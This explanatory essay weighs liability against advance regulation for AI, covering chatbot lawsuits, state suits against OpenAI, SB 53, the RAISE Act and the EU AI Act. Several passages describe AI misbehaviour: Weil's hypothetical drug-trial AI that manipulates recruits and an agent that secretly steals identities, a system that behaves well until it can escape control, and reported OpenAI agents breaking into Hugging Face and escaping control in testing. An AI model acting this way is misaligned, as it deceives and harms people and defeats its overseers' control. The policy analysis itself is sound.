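Suppose a filter would eliminate a 10% chance that a chatbot causes $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million. A company that refuses to spend $2 million on the filter is negligent, but if the filter costs $8 million, the company can leave it out and the victims bear any loss.

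Courts seldom calculate whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent, and for most AI risks nobody knows the probability of harm. Instead, a jury usually decides what a reasonably prudent person would have done. Following industry practice is no defence if the whole industry is careless, but companies don't have to adopt the latest research. Choi doubts that courts will find this standard easy to apply, because software experts have argued for decades about what counts as reasonable practice. He suggests that the standard for doctors, which accepts any established school of practice, may suit AI better.

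Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary safety standards already have some legal force because a court can use them to judge whether a company acted reasonably. A company's voluntary commitment may therefore count against it in a lawsuit.

### Strict liability and product liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. American law applies this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to treat the most advanced AI the same way.

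In the filter example, strict liability would make the company pay for the harm even if the filter cost $8 million. The company still wouldn't buy the filter, because paying for the harm would be cheaper. But it would have to count the expected $5 million in harm as a cost of releasing the chatbot, and if the chatbot was likely to earn less than that, the company would keep it off the market. Under negligence, the company could release the chatbot and ignore the cost of the harm.

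In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts applying negligence law to examine whether an AI company used standard safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the system at all. Similarly, when an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts consider whether the driver was drunk or speeding. They don't consider whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough.

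Choi objects that strict liability makes a company use what it knows about preventing harm, so it helps only if the company knows something useful. If nobody knows how to make a system safe at a reasonable cost, strict liability just penalizes the company. Weil would reply that a company in that position may do best to delay the system. Which of them is right depends largely on how much good the system would have done in the meantime.

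Product liability applies to defective products, which are those made badly, designed badly or sold without adequate warnings. Courts originally meant it to be strict, but Choi points out that most of it now depends on what was reasonable, much like negligence. In design cases, the injured person often has to describe a better design the company could have used.

That is difficult with a language model. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that nobody knows precisely why such a system chooses certain words over others. Plaintiffs have therefore focused on features around the model, such as a missing age check.

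### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That person or company then has a reason to prevent similar accidents, even if someone else was more to blame.

Imagine that a chatbot's mistakes cost 10,000 users $100 each, or $1 million in total. Each user could avoid the loss by spending $20 worth of time checking answers, or $200,000 in total. If the company could fix the fault for $50,000, it should bear the cost. If the fix cost $500,000, it would seem cheaper for users to prevent the losses, but only if they checked. The trials of warnings and automation bias suggest that many wouldn't, so the $200,000 figure can be misleading.

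Calabresi's idea also helps explain why the law usually makes an employer pay for careless acts that its employees commit in the course of their work. An engineer could rarely afford the damages, while the employer earns the profit and controls most of what makes mistakes likely, including deadlines, staffing and who can delay a launch. Making the company pay gives it a reason to listen to an engineer who objects.

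Companies can weaken this incentive by using contractors. Choi warns that an AI company might avoid responsibility for the people who compile and clean its data by not employing them. He would like closer legal scrutiny of the people who build AI, and he considers treating them as professionals like doctors, who can personally face malpractice claims.

Several companies may also contribute to one system. In the tutoring example, the AI company trained the chatbot to agree with people, and the deployer told it to keep pupils talking. If only one of them had to pay for the harm, the other would have little reason to change its part of the system.

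AI agents make it even harder to say who is responsible. Techdirt reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in August 2026 that when an agent is used to access a computer, federal hacking law treats a person, not the agent, as the one who gained access. That rules out blaming the software, but a court must still decide which person gained access.

### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with advance rules. He argued that the choice between them depends on four factors:

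1. whether companies or regulators know more about the risk
2. whether a company could pay for all the harm it might cause
3. whether anyone would sue it
4. how much each approach costs to run

He thought that knowledge and running costs generally favour liability, but that there is reason to set rules in advance when companies can't pay for the harm they cause or won't be sued for it. He expected that the best policy would often use both.

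AI companies usually know more about their models than any official does. Weil adds that liability can work while experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas a regulator must first settle on an acceptable level of risk. But Anthropic couldn't tell from its own tests whether its models had become dangerous, and each company sees only its own accidents, while a regulator could collect reports from every company.

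Whether anyone sues depends largely on the type of harm. Families who blame a chatbot for a death have sued in large numbers. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring program may never find out why, and someone who loses $20 because of a bad answer won't hire a lawyer. Courts often dismiss claims for purely financial losses, and Weil accepts that nobody could sue over AI-generated misinformation about an election. If victims recover compensation for only a tenth of the harm, a company that causes $100 million in harm expects to pay $10 million and will spend no more than that on precautions.

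A liability system costs little to run until someone gets hurt, whereas a licensing authority has to examine safe models as well as dangerous ones. But lawsuits are expensive, and several courts may have to study the same chatbot. One rule is almost certainly cheaper than thousands of lawsuits when a hazard is common and has a simple remedy, as with devices sold with the same default password.

### A company that can't pay

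The remaining factor, ability to pay, matters most for disasters. Suppose an AI company's system has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and the company could remove the risk for $50 million. The expected harm is $100 million, so the company should spend the money, and it would be negligent under the Hand formula if it didn't.

But if the company has only $2 billion, it can't lose more than that. It expects to pay 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million, so spending $50 million would be a bad investment. Strict liability doesn't help, because a court can't collect money that the company doesn't have. Liability alone would persuade the company to act only if it had more than $5 billion to lose.

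The largest AI companies are worth far more than $2 billion. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the state's petition values OpenAI at over $1.4 trillion. But a company's shares can collapse after a disaster, and Weil is concerned with catastrophes that kill a million people. At $10 million per death, the damages would be $10 trillion.

Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive. If the law required $10 billion of cover, an insurer would charge at least $100 million to insure the company without the precaution and much less with it, so the company would save money by spending the $50 million. A little over $3 billion of cover, on top of the company's own $2 billion, would be enough. But the company wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, because most of the premium would fund compensation that it could never have paid itself.

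Insurance encourages a company to take a precaution only if the insurer can tell whether the company has taken it, because otherwise the insurer will charge the same premium either way. Insurers have little experience of AI disasters. Weil says they would need better ways to test models in order to set premiums, and regulators would need them to decide how much cover to require.

Weil also proposes extra damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial struggles to recruit people honestly, so it manipulates them into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company could afford to pay for those injuries, but the case also shows that the system will deceive people, and a similar system with more power might have done far worse. Weil would add damages for that larger risk while the company can still pay them.

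In the worked example, a disaster would leave victims with $8 billion in uncompensated losses, which at a 1% probability is an expected shortfall of $80 million. If ten near misses occur for every disaster, the chance of a near miss is about 10%. Extra damages of $800 million for each near miss would then raise the company's expected payments by $80 million, to the full expected harm of $100 million. If near misses are no more common than disasters, the extra damages would have to be $8 billion, which the company couldn't pay. The table assumes that the precaution would prevent near misses too.

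| Situation | What the company expects to pay if it does nothing | Is it worth spending $50 million? |
|---|---|---|
| It could pay the full $10 billion | $100 million | Yes |
| It has $2 billion | $20 million | No |
| It has $2 billion and only a 50% chance of facing a suit | $10 million | No |
| It must insure for $10 billion | $100 million or more in premiums | Yes, if the insurer can check |
| It pays extra damages, with ten near misses per disaster | $100 million | Yes |
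| It pays extra damages, with one near miss per disaster | $40 million | No |

Weil's proposal therefore depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. By his estimate, 1,000 near misses per catastrophe would let extra damages cover harms up to 1,000 times as large as insurers could cover, while ten would let them cover harms only up to ten times as large. He points out that a system aware of its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, in which case there might be no near miss to punish. If near misses turn out to be rare, he thinks approval before release may be necessary. Courts would also have to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that didn't happen, and the two sides' experts would probably disagree.

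Legislators sometimes widen the gap deliberately. Since 1957, the United States has limited what nuclear companies must pay after an accident. Kierans and colleagues note that this arrangement gets money to victims quickly but does nothing to limit the harm itself. A $2 billion cap on liability would affect the AI company's decision just as if the company had only $2 billion.

### What have US courts decided?

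Most rulings on AI injuries so far have decided which claims can continue, not whether a company did anything wrong. The best-known case concerns a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he had become addicted to a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character. She sued the chatbot's maker, Character.AI, and Google, which had close ties to Character.AI.

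In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go ahead. She had to decide whether the chatbot was a product, because product liability doesn't normally cover services or ideas. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that it was a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". At that stage, she also declined to treat the chatbot's words as speech protected by the US Constitution.

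The law professor Eric Goldman argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge was wrong on both points. He thinks that words strung together are plainly speech, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it communicates. He also worries about her decision to let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component. If every company that supplies a model could be liable for whatever others build with it, these companies might stop letting others use their models.

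Mondaq reports that Garcia's case settled before the court reached the merits, so no higher court will resolve these questions in it. The newsletter scenarica says the settlement was one of several covering four states. A settlement can compensate a family and may make other companies more careful, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot was defective or caused the death.

The next major test is in San Francisco, where a court has coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including the one brought by Adam Raine's family. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software-based service", which matters because plaintiffs who can't use product liability generally have to prove carelessness.

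Plaintiffs can still win by proving negligence. In March 2026, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, although the court refused to extend product liability to them.

AI companies may also rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from many lawsuits over what other people post. A chatbot's replies don't fit that description well, since the company's own system writes them. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) found no ruling on whether the law covers such content. In March 2026, a federal court in California ruled in a case involving advertisements that Meta's AI tools had helped produce. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think that if other courts follow that decision, Section 230 may no longer protect companies from claims over such advertisements.

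In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't make a company immune from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. Meta therefore couldn't appeal before its trial. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that even services that eventually win will now face long, expensive cases. Such cases are hardest on small services, and they give any defendant a reason to settle a weak claim.

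Companies still win some of these cases. New York's top court ruled in favour of the social media companies in a case over a 2022 mass shooting (Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*). Some of the plaintiffs' victories are also narrow. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. The judge made no finding about what the chatbot did, because OpenAI had sought dismissal on the grounds that the family was already suing in another court (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

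### When companies blame the user

OpenAI's defence in the Raine case is that the boy broke its terms of use and got around its safeguards. In many American states, including California, a jury can divide responsibility between the parties. If the jury found a user 40% responsible for $10 million of harm, the company would pay $6 million.

OpenAI has used similar arguments elsewhere. A woman suing the company over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI responds that it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. scenarica reports that in a dispute over medical advice, a spokesperson pointed out that the terms of service warn users not to rely on ChatGPT alone for medical guidance.

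Warnings helped OpenAI win a case in May 2025, when a Georgia court rejected a man's claim that ChatGPT had defamed him. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that the warnings meant no reasonable person would take the output as fact, and that the company's efforts to reduce false statements showed it hadn't been negligent.

This ruling is hard to reconcile with the study in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to medical students' decisions. A warning may protect the company from lawsuits more than it protects users from mistakes. But the Georgia case was about harm to reputation, and a court might treat a physical injury differently.

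Reducing damages when the user is partly to blame can be justified. A company that had to pay for all the harm its customers caused would have to charge careful customers for the behaviour of reckless ones, and a user who expects full compensation may take less care. But reducing damages also gives the company less reason to prevent the harm, even when it could do so far more easily than the user, as when the user is a teenager in distress.

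### Three states sue OpenAI

State governments can sue over conduct that individuals could not easily challenge. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and Texas and California followed in the autumn.

| State | What it alleges | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and suicides | Penalties that could reach billions of dollars; personal liability for chief executive Sam Altman |
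| Texas | OpenAI deceived people about ChatGPT's safety and broke a law protecting children online | $10,000 per violation; a ban on ChatGPT for minors; independent safety reviews |
| California | OpenAI misled the public about safety and endangered it by testing AI agents without adequate safeguards | Court orders to change its practices; $2,500 per violation from each defendant; repayment and surrender of profits |

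The states have yet to prove these allegations. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) is the source for the details of Florida's complaint, and *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims, Seeks ChatGPT Ban* (WBAP, 2026) is the source for the penalties Texas wants.

California's case began with a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company, Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) says the state claims OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. OpenAI admits the break-in. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered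 changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

The size of the penalties depends on what counts as a violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. The orders to change OpenAI's practices may matter more, since they would work somewhat like a rule set in advance for one company.

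The Texas and California cases also make it riskier for companies to break safety promises, because a state can sue a company that misleads people about how safe it is. One danger is that companies will respond by promising less.

Officials also choose whom to sue, sometimes for political reasons. Klibanoff (2026) reports in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Elon Musk, who competes with OpenAI, was backing the Texas attorney general's campaign for the US Senate. The allegations may still be true, but a competitor with the same faults might not face the same suit.

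### New liability laws

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive resolves much of the argument about whether software is a product. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether people install it or use it online. Free, open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it as part of a business. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

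Under the directive, an injured person has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a link if one probably exists and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Injuries include medically recognised psychological harm, which could matter for people who use chatbots. Courts can reduce the damages if the user was partly at fault.

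However, the directive doesn't cover financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, including claims for some of these harms, but it dropped the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A job applicant whom an AI system treats unfairly therefore still depends largely on national laws and on EU rules against discrimination.

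American proposals take opposite approaches. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would cover wrongful conduct by an AI system that neither the user nor anyone who modified the system could have foreseen. He imagines an agent that is told to start a profitable business and secretly steals identities to do it. The victims might be unable to prove that the AI company had skipped any particular precaution. Under the bill, they could make the company pay by showing that the same conduct would be wrongful if a human had done it.

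In 2026, US senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI when people misuse it, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. By contrast, the White House recommends that states not hold AI companies liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. Congress gave gun manufacturers a similar protection in 2005. Weil argues that AI companies deserve it less because they can build safeguards against misuse, while nobody can make a gun that works for self-defence but not for murder.

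### Does liability make products safer?

Evidence from other industries is mixed. Workers' compensation, one of the better-studied kinds of liability, makes employers pay for injuries at work whoever was at fault. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that deaths at work in the United States would be more than a fifth higher without it. Larger firms pay higher premiums if they have more accidents, so preventing accidents saves them money. But the economist Price Fishback found that when American states introduced workers' compensation early in the 20th century, deaths in coal mines went up. Miners worked largely unsupervised, so mine owners may have found it cheaper to pay for accidents than to prevent them, and the miners may have taken more risks.

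Holding manufacturers liable may also make users less careful. In 1994 Congress largely exempted makers of small aircraft from lawsuits over planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that planes became less likely to crash once they passed that age. The most likely reason is that owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. Pilots have much more control over a crash than most users have over a chatbot's mistakes, so the result probably applies better to a business that deploys AI than to a child who talks to it.

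Lawsuits can also drive useful products off the market. Hundreds of families sued Merrell, claiming that its morning sickness drug, Bendectin, had caused birth defects. Merrell won most of the cases that went to trial, and studies found no good evidence that the drug was harmful, but the company stopped making it in 1983 because of the cost of defending the lawsuits. American women then had no approved drug for morning sickness until 2013, when the FDA approved a pill with the same two ingredients.

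In the mid-1980s, lawsuits drove the price of the whooping cough vaccine from well under a dollar a dose to more than $10, and some manufacturers left the market. In 1986 Congress created a fund, paid for by a tax on vaccines, that compensates people for certain vaccine injuries without proof of fault. The remaining manufacturers stayed in business, but they had less to fear from lawsuits, so the country relied more on the FDA to keep vaccines safe.

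These products greatly benefited people who never sued, and manufacturers couldn't charge for all of that benefit. Vaccination, for example, also protects the neighbours of the person vaccinated. Liability is more likely to discourage a useful product when its maker pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit. Some uses of AI, such as free medical information, may fit that description, but an AI companion that earns money by keeping teenagers talking fits it less well.

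Chatbot companies seem to respond to lawsuits. OpenAI announced its parental controls within weeks of the Raine family's suit. In November 2025, after several families had sued, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Bad publicity and pressure from regulators may have contributed to both decisions. Character.AI's ban probably protected some vulnerable teenagers but took something harmless away from many others, and no court had to weigh that benefit against the loss.

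## When do industry-wide rules work, and what do they cost?

Advance rules can cover the cases that Shavell thought liability handles badly, where a company couldn't pay for a disaster or its victims wouldn't sue. But they work only if somebody can tell when a company breaks them. New York City's law on hiring algorithms has had little visible effect, largely because the city can't tell which employers the law covers. California, by contrast, could take Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways after an incident that the company said injured nobody.

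### Four kinds of advance rule

A government that wants chatbots to respond safely to teenagers in distress could write any of four kinds of rule, each of which would require its regulator to observe something different.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the regulator must be able to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish how often the chatbot fails to refer teenagers in crisis to help | Which companies the rule covers, whether they published, and whether the figures are true |
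| Required process | Test the chatbot on crisis conversations before each release | Whether the company ran the tests, and ran them properly |
| Performance standard | Refer teenagers to help in at least 99% of crisis conversations | How often the chatbot really does so |
| Licence | Get an authority's approval before offering the chatbot to minors | Whether the company's evidence is good enough, and whether anyone is operating without approval |

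Disclosure rules are the cheapest to enforce, but a company can publish a terrible figure without changing what it does. A required process can become a formality, as may have happened with Ontario's surgical checklists.

A performance standard needs a good measurement. Shared factory passwords are easy to check for, but a chatbot that fails one teenager in a hundred will pass many tests. If an inspector tried 100 conversations, the chance of seeing no failure would be 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). It would take about 300 conversations to cut that chance to 5%, and about 30,000 if the chatbot failed one teenager in 10,000. The system also has to behave the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits in tests but exceeded them on the road.

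A licensing requirement makes a company show that its product is safe before selling it, as the FDA's rules did with thalidomide, but it delays safe products as well as dangerous ones.

### What binds AI companies in December 2026?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure rule for frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, companies must publish a report on each new model before deploying it. Companies must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent. The largest companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

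According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the law sets no specific standards and only requires companies to explain whether and how they manage these risks. But a company must then follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

No penalties under SB 53 appear to be public. The clearest accusation is from the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, which says OpenAI broke the law at least three times. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI promised in its framework to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released three models without publishing any tiers. The company says it is confident that it complied, and it did publish assessments under a different internal policy.

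The law also did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered it below the reporting threshold. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) explains that a company has to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in physically hurt nobody. California's lawsuit over the break-in relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

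New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state can't have enforced it yet. It resembles SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state is still hiring staff to run the law. In September, Spangler reported the first full-time hire at the state's new AI oversight office (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and in November the attorney general announced an enforcement unit.

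The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, sets duties for companies that make general-purpose models, and regulates high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on model makers since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine model makers. But lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk uses until December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. For AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as machinery, they have postponed the rules until August 2028.

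| Law | Main duties | In force | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models; report serious incidents | Since January 2026 | No public penalty |
| RAISE Act | Similar, with registration and faster incident reports | From January 2027 | Not yet possible |
| EU AI Act: banned uses | Don't sell or use the banned systems | Since February 2025 | No public fine |
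| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Document models; assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Information requests reported; no public fine |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Not yet possible |

Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the Commission sent information requests about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 companies on 1 September.

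The US Congress has passed no comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Bill; not law |
| MONITOR Act | A licence: companies need approval before releasing an advanced model | Bill; not law |
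| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft; not law |

None of the three would override stronger state laws. The federal government does have some older powers, such as export controls. It used these in June 2026 to block non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

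### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 and notices to applicants from only 13. Many of the others may not use such tools, so this doesn't prove that they broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and in practice employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer can conclude that its recruiters make the real decisions, and nobody outside the company can easily check.

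The published audits report an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and almost every published ratio was above that. Either most of the tools are fair or employers with bad results didn't publish them. Employers had good reason to withhold a low ratio, since it could help a rejected applicant sue, while not publishing rarely had any consequences.

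In 2025, auditors for New York's state comptroller examined the city's enforcement. The responsible agency had received only two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

A repeat violation can bring a $1,500 fine, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a year of illegal use could cost about $550,000. But the city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, let alone that nobody audited it.

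### How California could stop Waymo

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets.

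California could act this quickly because a company needs the state's permission to run driverless cars. The permit sets the conditions in which the cars may drive, and officials can narrow or suspend it if they judge the risk unreasonable. The state had already suspended the permits of Waymo's competitor Cruise in October 2023, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet.

| | Hiring law | Driverless car permits |
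|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the rule applies | In practice, the employer | The state |
| How officials learn of a problem | Mostly from complaints by applicants | From company reports, police and anyone on the road |
| What the rule demands | An audit and its publication, with no pass mark | Safe driving within approved conditions |
| What officials can do | Impose a fine after finding a violation | Narrow or suspend the permit |

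Some of the difference comes from how visible violations are, not from how the rules are designed. Anyone can see a car in a closed lane, but an unfair rejection looks just like a fair one. If the city required permits for hiring tools, it would know who uses them. That would be an improvement, but officials would still need data on applicants to detect bias.

Stopping a product quickly also has downsides. Waymo calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that advantage also holds on freeways, some passengers who switch to human drivers will get hurt because of the ban. But Waymo produced this figure itself, and an average over all its driving doesn't show how safe its cars are on freeways, let alone around construction work.

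Officials are more likely to be blamed for harm from a product they approved than for harm that a product they blocked would have prevented, which can make them too cautious. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that this had happened with medicines. After Congress tightened the rules in 1962, the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell by more than half, and he found little sign that the remaining ones were better. The number also fell in Britain, so the law probably wasn't the only cause, but people may still have died because of delays in approving drugs.

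### Do rules lock in early guesses?

Lawmakers have to write rules for AI before they know which dangers will matter most. SB 53 reflects a guess that a serious loss of control would injure somebody, and the Hugging Face break-in proved that guess wrong within seven months. The law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is another guess. If companies learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, the law won't apply to some models it was meant to cover.

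The EU revised its AI Act before many of the rules took effect. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The bodies responsible for writing technical standards for high-risk uses missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, and lawmakers had already postponed the high-risk rules, partly because of the delay. Job applicants must therefore wait longer for protection, and companies that prepared early have spent money on meeting rules that were then postponed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the postponement delayed the law's excessive demands without fixing them.

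This problem affects disclosure rules less because they let companies choose their own methods. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, treats the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy.

The public will have to wait for this evidence, because California's first annual summary of incidents isn't due until 2027, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Like lawsuits over broken promises, a rule that makes companies follow their own frameworks may also lead them to promise less. For example, OpenAI might have avoided the Midas Project's accusation by never mentioning risk tiers.

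### Do rules favour large firms?

Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same whatever a company's size. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. The higher figure is 8% of annual revenue for a firm that earns €500,000 and less than 0.01% for one that earns €500 million.

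The best evidence on this comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018:

- Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that a week later, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers. They dropped small suppliers more often than large ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Both effects had faded by the end of the year.
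- Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente estimated that the law cut the profits of exposed companies by 8% on average. Small technology companies lost nearly twice as much, while large ones were hardly affected.
- Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones.

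Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, and these figures don't include what people gained in privacy. But the fall in new apps matters more than the loss of old ones, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular.

The GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles personal data, including someone making an app alone at home. The EU's rules on high-risk uses may have similar effects because they also cover many small firms. SB 53 and RAISE reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which should largely avoid the problem. But a small company with a dangerous model then faces lighter rules.

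### Do companies end up writing the rules?

Companies that face regulation care about the details more than anyone else, so they may shape a rule to suit them. The history of California's SB 53 supports this worry. According to CSIS, legislators added compulsory outside audits in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the law became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit requirement after fierce opposition. CSIS found that, across the states, the strictest bills failed and those that matched industry practice passed.

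A rule that copies industry practice can still be useful. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that SB 53 mostly codifies what major companies already claim to do. Such a rule changes little for a company that actually follows the practice, but it stops careless competitors from gaining an advantage by doing less and makes the practice harder to abandon. SB 53's largest fine, $1 million, is too small to do this reliably. If skipping safety work were worth $150 million a year, as in the earlier game between two companies, a single fine would hardly matter.

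Industry doesn't always win, however. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires outside audits. Companies also change their positions. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law it now wants to strengthen. OpenAI may have learned from the break-in, may want to impose costs on competitors, or both.

Experts are also hard to find outside the companies. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another to the California agency that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. A regulator that hires from such a small pool will find it hard to stay independent of the industry, though these moves don't show that anyone's advice was biased.

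### Do rules push activity elsewhere?

The GDPR does seem to have deterred some investment. In an early version of their study, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman estimated that the number of weekly venture capital deals for young technology companies in the EU fell by about 18% relative to the US after the law took effect. Their data covered only the first months, when investors were least certain how regulators would apply the law.

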